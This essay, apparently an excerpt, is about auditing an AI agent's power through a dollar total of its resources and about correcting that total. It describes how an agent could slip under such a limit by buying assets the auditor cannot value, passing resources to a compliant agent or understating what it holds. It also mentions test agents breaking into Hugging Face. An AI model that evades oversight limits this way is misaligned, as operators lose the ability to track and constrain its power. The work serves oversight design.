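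Both traders learned to trade cautiously. When there was little random trading in the market, their profits over 1,000 sessions averaged about 10 percent more than they would have earned by competing. If the price moved sharply, which could mean that one of them had traded heavily, both traded heavily for about two rounds and then became cautious again.

When there was a lot of random trading, the programs traded cautiously for a different reason. A heavy trade sometimes lost a lot of money through bad luck. The program then rarely tried it again, so it never learned that the trade was usually profitable. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity". In both cases, prices reflected less of the programs' information, which would have made those prices worse weights for a dollar total.

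Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion requires a secret agreement and that these programs made none. Whether there was an agreement matters for the law, but an auditor who uses the price gets the same wrong figure either way.

It is less clear how far these results apply to real markets. In both studies, the same two agents meet repeatedly and no new competitor can enter. Fish and colleagues say their market leaves out many real complexities, and Dou and colleagues present their simulations as a proof of concept. The trading programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to stabilize, and increasing the number of informed traders reduced their excess profits.

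Some results don't depend on those exact set-ups. *Institutional AI* (2026) builds on an earlier experiment in which firms run by language models divided several markets among themselves without communicating directly. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Adams and others of real companies, in which markups grew faster at firms that had adopted AI pricing, though those firms may have differed from the rest in other ways.

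The experiments are a good reason to distrust prices where a few AI agents do most of the trading. The CFTC has a similar worry about dominant firms in compute. The experiments don't show how wrong the price of an H100-hour might be.

### Buying what the auditor doesn't count

An agent that can't influence any price can still lower its dollar total by changing what it holds. Suppose the example agent's operator limits its total to $50,000, so the agent has to cut its current $57,520 by at least $7,520. A programmer offers to write custom software for $8,000 that would save the agent $7,000 worth of chip time. The auditor would count the software as $0 because nobody else would buy it.

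The agent would turn the offer down if there were no limit, but under the limit it does better to buy the software than to return $8,000 to its operator. Its total falls by $8,000 to $49,520, but it gives up only $1,000 of value. If the software saved $12,000 of chip time, the agent would buy it even without a limit, and its total would fall while it became more capable.

A penalty has a similar effect. Write p for the price of a resource, v for what it is worth to the agent, and α for the fraction of the price that the auditor counts. Suppose training subtracts t dollars from the reward for every dollar in the total. Keeping the cash is worth p − tp to the agent, and buying the resource is worth v − tαp, so the agent buys if

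v > p − t(1 − α)p.

The last term works like a discount on anything the auditor undercounts. If t is 0.1, the agent would buy the $8,000 software as long as it was worth more than $7,200. When the auditor counts a resource in full, α is 1 and there is no discount.

Norway's wealth tax creates the same kind of discount. *Extensions to the Wealth Tax Neutrality Framework* (Frøseth, 2026) lists the share of each asset's market value that counted towards the tax in 2026. The last column applies the basic 1 percent rate to an owner already above the tax-free threshold.

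| Asset | Share of market value counted | Yearly tax on 1 million kroner |
|---|---|---|
| Bank deposits | 100% | 10,000 kroner |
| Listed shares | 80% | 8,000 kroner |
| Holiday home | 30% | 3,000 kroner |
| Main home, up to 10 million kroner | 25% | 2,500 kroner |

Frøseth shows that, for a standard kind of investor, a tax that counts every asset at the same fraction of its value doesn't affect which assets the investor chooses. He calculates that under Norway's unequal fractions, an investor would hold about 1 percentage point more of their wealth in shares than under equal treatment, and about 19 points more in their main home. The second figure is only a rough guide, because the calculation leaves out the difficulty of selling a house and the owner's use of it as a place to live.

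The same reasoning applies to a dollar total. If an auditor counted every resource, including cash, at 80 percent of its value, the agent would have no reason to prefer one resource to another. The example agent's total counts cash at 100 percent and its credential and contacts at zero, which is a bigger gap than any in the Norwegian table. A limit on the total would therefore push an agent towards access and relationships, the resources an auditor knows least about.

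Debt can widen the gap between what an owner holds and what is counted. Norway's wealth tax used to let owners deduct a loan in full even if they had spent it on an asset that was taxed at a discount. At the discount that applied to shares before 2023, 10 million kroner of shares counted as 5.5 million. If the owner had borrowed 8 million to buy them, the purchase reduced the owner's other taxable wealth by 2.5 million. Norway now reduces the deduction by the same percentage as the asset's value. An auditor who subtracted an agent's debts from its total would face this problem whenever the agent borrowed to buy something the auditor didn't count.

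### How people respond to wealth taxes

Wealth taxes give people a reason to lower their measured wealth. Several studies have tried to separate real changes in what people own from changes in what they report.

Sweden taxed wealth above a threshold at a single rate from 1991 until it abolished the tax in 2007. Banks and other outsiders reported some assets to the tax agency, and taxpayers reported the rest (American Economic Association, *Wealth taxes (and how to evade them)*). In *Behavioral Responses to Wealth Taxes*, Seim (2017) estimated that a 1 percent rise in the share of wealth people keep after tax raises their taxable wealth by 0.09 to 0.27 percent.

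Seim then compared what taxpayers reported with records the tax agency couldn't see. Around a third of the response to the tax came from people understating the value of their assets. Further comparisons suggested that people were evading or avoiding the tax rather than saving less. In an earlier draft, *Real or Evasion Responses to the Wealth Tax?* (2012), he matched tax records with ability tests from military enlistment and found that people with higher scores responded more. If the same is true of AI agents, a dollar total would be least reliable for the most capable ones.

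In a Swiss study also called *Behavioral Responses to Wealth Taxes*, Brülhart, Gruber and colleagues (2022) found that cutting the tax rate by 1 percentage point raised reported wealth by at least 43 percent after six years. Seim's estimates would imply a rise of less than 1 percent from the same cut.

Records from two cantons suggest that 24 percent of the Swiss effect came from taxpayers moving and 20 percent from higher house prices. Extra saving explained little of the rest, so Brülhart and colleagues suspect substantial evasion. In Switzerland, only the owner reports financial wealth to the tax authorities.

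A French reform provides a more direct test, because it relaxed the reporting rules for taxpayers below a certain level of wealth. *Tax Design, Information, and Elasticities* (Garbinti, Goupille-Lebret and colleagues, 2024) finds that annual growth in their reported wealth was 20 percent lower on average. Their wages and investment income, which employers and banks reported, didn't respond. If these people had really become poorer, their investment income should have fallen too.

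Where third parties report most wealth, people have to make a real change, such as moving, to lower their tax. *Behavioral Responses to Wealth Taxation* (2023) examines a Norwegian municipality that cut its wealth tax rate. A cut of 1 percentage point raised average taxable wealth there by 66.6 percent, mostly because wealthy people moved in. They had the same wealth as before, but it was now counted in a different place. An agent could do something similar by passing resources to another agent that follows its requests. The dollar total should still include those resources because the first agent controls them, but the auditor would have to know about the arrangement.

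Households also shift into lightly taxed assets, but slowly. In his review of the Norwegian and Swiss evidence, Frøseth reports that they take about five years to adjust fully. An AI agent could exchange cash for software in an afternoon, though it would still need months to build a supplier's trust.

### Banks that calculate their own weights

Banking rules use a weighted sum, like the dollar total. A regulator multiplies each of a bank's loans by a weight for its risk, adds up the results, and requires the bank's owners to fund a minimum share of the sum, traditionally 8 percent. A €1 million loan with a weight of 100 percent requires €80,000 from the owners, and one with a weight of 50 percent requires €40,000. Banks prefer a low total because it lets them lend more with the same amount of their owners' money.

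From 2007, German banks could apply to calculate these weights with their own risk models. The economists Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig compared loans under the new system with loans that still had standard weights. The banks' models underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. The banks also charged higher interest on loans under the new system, which suggests they knew about the extra risk and left it out of the figures they gave the regulator.

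The low estimates were a change in reporting, but they had real effects. Large banks, which were more likely to use their own models, needed less funding from their owners and expanded their lending. An auditor who asked an agent to estimate the value of its own credential or contacts would give it the same incentive to estimate low.

### Do current agents behave this way?

The evidence about limits and penalties comes from people and banks, so it may not carry over to AI agents. Fish and colleagues' pricing experiments and Dou and colleagues' trading experiments did test AI systems, but those agents were meant to maximise profits and had no measure of their own wealth to keep low. The results show that AI systems can influence prices in small simulated markets, but they don't show that an agent would do so to stay under a limit.

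Current agents may also be too bad at choosing resources to take much advantage of a flawed measure, as Lyu and colleagues' experiment with failed programming tasks suggests.

However, an agent can respond to a penalty without a plan. The trading programs in Dou and colleagues' experiments had no information about who they were trading against or how their profits arose. They repeated whatever had been profitable before. If training subtracts a dollar total from an agent's reward, it will tend to reinforce any purchase that lowers the total without reducing the rest of the reward much, whatever first led the agent to make it.

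A limit that appears only in an agent's instructions is different because it affects the agent's choices only if the agent takes it into account. The wording could matter a lot, given how much a few sentences changed the prices in Fish and colleagues' experiments.

An operator could test for this by giving the same tasks to two groups of copies of an agent, one with a limit and one without, and comparing what they buy. Suppose the copies with the limit have totals $8,000 lower on average, but have spent $7,000 more on things the auditor doesn't count. Most of the drop would then come from a shift to uncounted purchases, and the auditor would still have to find out what those purchases let the copies do.

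## How could the dollar total be corrected?

The example agent's total of $57,520 overstates the cash the agent could raise and leaves out its credential and supplier relationship. An auditor could use better weights, add limits that don't depend on weights, or decline to rank two agents when the weights are too uncertain. The table lists six possible corrections.

| Correction | Error it reduces | Data it needs |
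|---|---|---|
| Report a range from liquidation value to replacement cost | One price stands in for several different values | Buying and selling prices for the whole holding |
| Discount assets that sell slowly | The total overstates the cash an agent could raise | Trading volumes and past sales |
| Estimate shadow prices in tests | A resource is worth more or less to this agent than its price | Thousands of test runs with different resources |
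| Make the agent declare a price at which it must sell | Outsiders don't know what an asset is worth to the agent | A public register, and buyers who could use the asset |
| Limit each resource separately | A modest total can include a dangerous amount of one resource | An inventory in physical units |
| Rank two agents only if all plausible weights agree | The ranking depends on doubtful prices | A range for every weight |

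### A range for the example agent

An auditor could report both the liquidation value of everything the agent holds and the most it would lose if someone took everything away. For chip time, the second figure is the replacement cost. The tokens are harder to value because the trading pool couldn't supply another 20,000 at any price. But if the agent wanted them only for database searches, it could pay $1 in cash for each search, so losing the tokens would cost it at most $20,000. Accountants call what an owner would lose without an asset its *deprival value*, and this can be much less than the cost of an identical asset.

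The credential and the supplier relationship add nothing to the first figure. Their upper figures are the highest of the earlier estimates: $24,000 for using the client's idle chips with little chance of discovery, and $12,000 for losing the supplier's favours for good. Both amounts depend on invented assumptions.

| Holding | Liquidation value | Largest estimated loss | Difference | Share of the total difference |
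|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | $20,000 | $20,000 | $0 | 0% |
| Chip time | $11,680 | $17,520 | $5,840 | 11.3% |
| Tokens | $10,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 | 19.3% |
| Credential | $0 | $24,000 | $24,000 | 46.3% |
| Supplier relationship | $0 | $12,000 | $12,000 | 23.1% |
| **Total** | **$41,680** | **$93,520** | **$51,840** | **100%** |

The range is therefore $41,680 to $93,520, and the two holdings first counted as zero account for 69 percent of its width. If the auditor raised their lower figures to $7,550 and $2,700, the earlier estimates for a client that watches its chips closely and an agent that easily wins over new suppliers, the two holdings would still account for 62 percent. Knowing chip prices exactly would narrow the range by at most $5,840, so the auditor would probably learn more by asking the client about its security.

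The midpoint of this range has no particular meaning, because the two ends measure different things. The upper figure would be much higher if the credential let the agent move money out of the client's bank account, so it isn't a true maximum.

### Discounts for slow-selling assets

A lender who accepts an asset as security usually lends less than its market price, in case the borrower defaults and the lender has to sell the asset in a hurry. The gap is called a *haircut*. Bank regulators apply similar discounts when they check how much cash a bank could raise in a crisis.

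Suppose an auditor counts cash in full, takes 40 percent off chip time and 60 percent off the token. The example agent's total becomes

$20,000 + 0.6 × $17,520 + 0.4 × $20,000 = $38,512.

This is a little less than the $41,680 the agent could raise. A careful lender would want a slightly low figure, because overvaluing the assets may lose the lender money, while undervaluing them only means missing some business.

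For someone trying to limit an agent's power, valuing its assets too low is more dangerous than valuing them too high. A 40 percent discount lowers the dollar total, but the agent still has all 5,840 of its chip-hours. Under a $50,000 limit, an agent could hold 16,667 chip-hours if each is valued at the full price of $3, but 27,778 if each is valued at the discounted price of $1.80.

Thin markets make this worse, because the discount for slow sales is largest for some of the holdings that an agent would find hardest to replace, such as the tokens. The discount makes sense when estimating how much cash the agent could raise by selling, but a cautious limit on its power should use replacement cost or value in use, whichever is relevant to the agent.

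### Shadow prices from experiments

An operator can estimate a shadow price by giving copies of an agent different resources and comparing how often they succeed. Suppose copies with the usual resources complete 50 percent of a varied set of tasks, and copies with either an extra 100 chip-hours or an extra $1,000 complete 52 percent. The 100 chip-hours are then worth $1,000 to the agent, so the shadow price of a chip-hour is $10, more than three times its market price of $3.

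Estimates like this need a lot of data. With 10,000 independent runs of each version, a gain of 2 percentage points has a margin of error of about 1.4 points. Even if the operator knew the effect of the extra cash exactly, the shadow price of a chip-hour could be anywhere from about $3 to $17. Giving every version the same tasks would reduce the error, but the operator would still need separate tests for each resource, and more tests for combinations of resources that might be complements.

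Tests could also put a value on the credential. The operator could give some copies administrator access to a replica of the client's network, then find out how much extra cash would help the other copies as much. This would measure the value of everything the credential makes possible in the replica, not just the value of one more unit. The replica would need strong security, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were also being tested.

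The results depend on which tasks the operator chooses and how it scores them. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, offer one way to score many possible goals together. They designed it to measure how much power people have, so that an AI system could try to increase it. If C₁, C₂ and so on are a person's chances of attaining each possible goal, reduced for any delay, then

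power = log₂(C₁^ζ + C₂^ζ + …).

Heitzig and Potham derive this form from a list of conditions that a measure of power should meet. The conditions require ζ to be greater than 1, so that reliable options count for more than unlikely ones, and Heitzig and Potham suggest a value of 2. With that value, someone who is sure to attain any one of four goals they choose has a power of log₂ 4 = 2. Someone with a 50 percent chance at each of 16 goals has the same power, because 16 × 0.5² is also 4. If ζ were 3, the second person's power would be only 1. An auditor who applied this formula to an AI agent wouldn't need prices to score its success, but would have to choose ζ and the list of goals.

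Countries can't run such experiments on themselves, so economists estimate national shadow prices from other evidence. In *Sustainability and the measurement of wealth*, Arrow, Dasgupta and colleagues (2012) estimated them for the United States, China, Brazil, India and Venezuela to test whether each country was passing on enough wealth to maintain people's wellbeing. They used market prices for some assets, and for others they adjusted the market price or used other evidence. For example, they valued oil at its average price of $20.21 a barrel minus the cost of extracting it, so a barrel in the ground was worth $2.48 in the United States and $15.87 in Venezuela.

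Health has no market price, so they used estimates of how much people value a longer life. Economists often infer these from the extra pay that workers receive for dangerous jobs. By this method, the average American had $6.3 million of health and about $0.3 million of everything else, including land, buildings, machines and education. Health was the hardest asset to price, and it made up about 95 percent of the total.

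Including health also changed the trends. From 1995 to 2000, China's wealth per person grew by 2.92 percent a year with health excluded and by 0.13 percent with it included, before an adjustment for technological progress. In Brazil and Venezuela, including health turned a fall in wealth per person into a rise.

Arrow and colleagues then tried other values for health. Using $1 million per life in every country barely changed the growth rates, because health still outweighed everything else. Including health affected the results far more than the exact value assigned to it. In a reply to commentators, Arrow, Dasgupta and colleagues acknowledge that moving from theory to measurement in economics almost always involves compromises.

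An auditor of AI agents faces a similar decision about access. If the example agent's credential could move $2 million out of the client's account and the auditor counted the full amount, the credential would make up 97 percent of the agent's total. Doubling the agent's chip time would then raise the total by less than 1 percent.

### A price the agent must accept

Instead of running experiments, the operator could ask the agent what each asset is worth to it, but an agent with a limit on its total has a reason to give low figures. In the 1960s, the economist Arnold Harberger proposed a way to discourage owners from undervaluing their property for tax. They would pay tax on the value they declared, but anyone could force them to sell at that price.

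*Property Is Only Another Name for Monopoly* (Posner and Weyl, 2017) develops the idea into a general system of ownership, with a tax of roughly 5 to 10 percent a year on most assets. Posner's *Property Is Another Name for Monopoly* explains the incentive using a house. An owner who declared its value as 1 cent would pay almost no tax, but someone would soon buy it for 1 cent.

The right tax rate also discourages owners from declaring too much. Let v be what an asset is worth to its owner, P the declared price, t the yearly tax rate, and s(P) the chance that a buyer willing to pay P appears within a year. The owner's expected gain from declaring P is

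s(P) × (P − v) − t × P.

When the declared price P is near the true value v, raising it by a dollar adds s(v) to this gain and costs t in tax. The owner does best by declaring the true value when t equals s(v), which is the rule in Posner and Weyl's book *Radical Markets*.

For example, suppose an asset is worth $10,000 to its owner, and each year there is a 10 percent chance that a buyer willing to pay that much appears. At a tax of 10 percent, declaring an extra $100 costs the owner $10 in tax and brings in at most an extra $10 on average. Declaring $100 less saves $10 in tax but loses at least $10 on average through forced sales. At a tax of 5 percent, declaring an extra $100 costs only $5, so the owner declares more than the asset is worth.

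For the example agent, the operator could take the tax out of its budget and let other agents buy its chip time at the declared price. This wouldn't work for the custom software that saves the agent $7,000 of chip time. Nobody else can use the software, so s(P) is zero at any price, and the agent can declare it to be worth $1 without risk of losing it.

The threat of a sale is itself the problem with the credential, because a criminal could pay the agent the declared price and become an administrator of the client's systems. The client never agreed to a sale at any price. Setting a very high price wouldn't protect the client, because the most dangerous buyer might be willing to pay the most.

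Fennell (2019) relates the scheme to Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed's classification of legal rights. One of their categories covers things that others can take against the owner's will if they pay for them, and Fennell notes that the owner could set the price in advance. Another category, *inalienability*, covers things that the law doesn't let people sell, and a client's credential should be in this category.

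The operator could instead ask how much the agent would accept to give up the credential, and reserve the right to cancel it by paying that price. No outsider would then gain access. An agent that declared $1,000 for a credential worth $7,550 would risk losing $6,550. But the agent would have little reason to be honest if it knew the operator needed it to keep maintaining the client's software.

### Separate limits

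The operator could also limit each resource separately, which doesn't require prices. It could keep an overall limit of $60,000 and allow the example agent at most eight chips at a time, $20,000 in cash and access to one client's systems. The agent then couldn't exchange its tokens to run more than eight chips at once, even though the exchange wouldn't change its dollar total.

Such limits work well when the operator knows about a threshold. If a dangerous program needs nine connected chips, a limit of eight stops the agent from running it, whatever chips cost that month. A limit of $2,000 on purchases the auditor can't value would also have blocked the $8,000 software purchase that brought the agent's total under $50,000.

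Separate limits can miss dangerous combinations. Suppose one credential lets an agent prepare payments at a bank and another lets it approve them. Each might be harmless alone, but under a limit of two credentials the agent could hold both and make payments without anyone checking them. The operator could write a rule for this pair, but the number of pairs grows quickly as kinds of resource are added. An agent with 40 kinds of resource has 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs, before counting combinations of three or more.

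The limits also have to fit the agent's job. An agent that trains models may need hundreds of chips and hardly any cash, while one that pays suppliers needs plenty of cash and few chips. If the operator sets every limit high enough for both, either agent could become much more powerful than its job requires. Also keeping an overall limit would help by stopping an agent from reaching all the separate limits at once.

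### Ranking agents without exact weights

An auditor who can't agree on prices with other experts may still be able to agree on which agent holds more. Let dᵢ be the amount of resource i that a rival agent holds, minus the amount the example agent holds. The rival ranks higher under every plausible set of weights if

p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + … + pₙdₙ > 0

for all of them. If each weight can vary freely within its own range, the auditor needs only one calculation to check this. It uses the lowest weight for each resource of which the rival has more, and the highest for each resource of which it has less. If the result is still positive, the rival ranks higher under all the weights.

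The table compares the example agent with three invented rivals. The weights are the ranges from the earlier table: $2 to $3 for a chip-hour, $0.50 to $1 for a token, up to $24,000 for the credential and up to $12,000 for the supplier relationship.

| Rival's holdings | Rival's dollar total | Rival's value minus the example agent's | Higher under all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 in cash | $60,000 | −$33,520 to +$18,320 | Neither |
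| $20,000 in cash, 4,000 chip-hours, 20,000 tokens | $52,000 | −$41,520 to −$3,680 | The example agent |
| $55,000 in cash, 5,840 chip-hours, an equally useful credential | $72,520 | +$3,000 to +$25,000 | The rival |

The first rival's dollar total is only $2,480 higher than the example agent's, and it is higher only because the credential and the relationship count as zero. With these ranges, the auditor can't rank the two.

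The third rival has a value between $66,680 and $96,520, which overlaps with the example agent's range of $41,680 to $93,520. The rival still ranks higher under every set of weights, because the two agents have the same chip time and equally useful credentials, which add the same amount to both totals whatever they are worth. Comparing two agents under the same weights can therefore show which ranks higher even when their ranges overlap.

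Choosing a plausible range of weights still takes judgement. If any positive weights were plausible, one agent would rank above another only if it had at least as much of every resource and more of at least one. Otherwise, a critic could reverse the ranking by putting nearly all the weight on a resource that the first agent had less of. Few pairs of real agents would meet this condition. Narrower ranges allow more pairs to be ranked, and a single price for each resource ranks every pair, some of them wrongly.

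Even when different weights rank agents the same way, the ranking can be wrong if resources are complements. Suppose two agents can't trade, and each can achieve √(cash × compute), with both resources measured in thousands of dollars. The first has 100 of cash and 0.5 of compute, and the second has 20 of each. The first agent's total is higher at market prices (100.5 against 40) and remains higher if compute's weight is tripled (101.5 against 80). But the first agent can achieve only 7.1, while the second can achieve 20.

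### Indices that don't use prices

Some researchers avoid prices by scoring several aspects of power or ability and combining the scores. *The AI Power Disparity Index*, by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, proposes a design for measuring the power that groups such as technology companies, governments, universities and the public have over one another, but includes no data. Although the index is meant for groups of people and organisations, not a single AI agent's holdings, the paper usefully distinguishes between what someone has and what they can get others to do.

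The design describes each relationship by the resources one party has, the means it can use, the actions of the other that it can affect, how much it changes the chance of each action, and the costs to both. Suppose the supplier's purchasing manager waives rush fees for 20 percent of strangers' orders and 90 percent of the example agent's. Under this design, the agent's power includes that 70-percentage-point difference. An auditor could measure it without deciding what the favour is worth in dollars.

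But an agent could have a lot of compute and no influence over anyone. This index would count its chips only as a possible means of influencing others, while a measure of power as the ability to attain goals should also count what the agent can do alone.

Kim and colleagues warn that the different aspects of power may not be comparable, so their design lets users compare them one at a time or add them up. A panel of experts from companies, governments, universities and civil society would choose the groups, measures and data. Its members would answer rounds of questions, seeing a summary of the others' views after each round, until the answers stopped changing. This avoids depending on market prices, but the result could depend on who is on the panel.

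Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, scores AI systems from 0 to 1 on ten aspects of their performance, including planning, memory and the use of tools. He multiplies the scores instead of adding them:

index = (x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × x₁₀^w₁₀)^(1/W),

where each x is a score, each w is its weight, and W is the sum of the weights. With just two equally weighted scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the index would be 0.3, while their ordinary average is 0.5. A system that scores zero on anything with a positive weight gets an index of zero. Chojecki also sets minimum scores for most of the abilities at each level of his scale, much as an operator could set separate limits beside a total.

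The index measures what a system can do, so a capable agent could score highly while controlling almost nothing. Prices affect the index mainly through one of its ten scores, which divides the tasks completed per hour by their cost. The weights and the scale for each score are matters of judgement. The weights are 1.5 for a system's ability to improve itself, 0.5 for physical action and 1 for everything else. On a scale with a baseline of 0.4 and a target of 0.9, a raw result of 0.5 gives a score of 0.2. Raising the baseline to 0.5 would reduce that score, and therefore the whole index, to zero.

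Chojecki also measures how much the index rises for each unit of resources a system uses. This resembles a shadow price, but he first converts chip time, software fees and staff time into a single unit. That conversion already requires the weights the auditor needs, so this measure can't supply them.

An auditor could still multiply an agent's holdings together, raising each to an exponent first. Prices would then not affect how two agents rank. If chips doubled in price, the value of every agent's compute would double, and all the scores would rise by the same factor. The ranking would depend on the exponents instead. With equal exponents, an agent with 20 units each of cash and compute ranks above one with 39 of cash and 1 of compute. With an exponent of 0.9 on cash and 0.1 on compute, the second agent ranks higher, with a score of 27 against 20.

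Multiplication suits resources that are useless without each other, such as the bottling press and its mould. It would give absurd results for the example agent's full list of holdings, because an agent with $1 million in cash and a thousand chips would score zero if it had no administrator credential.
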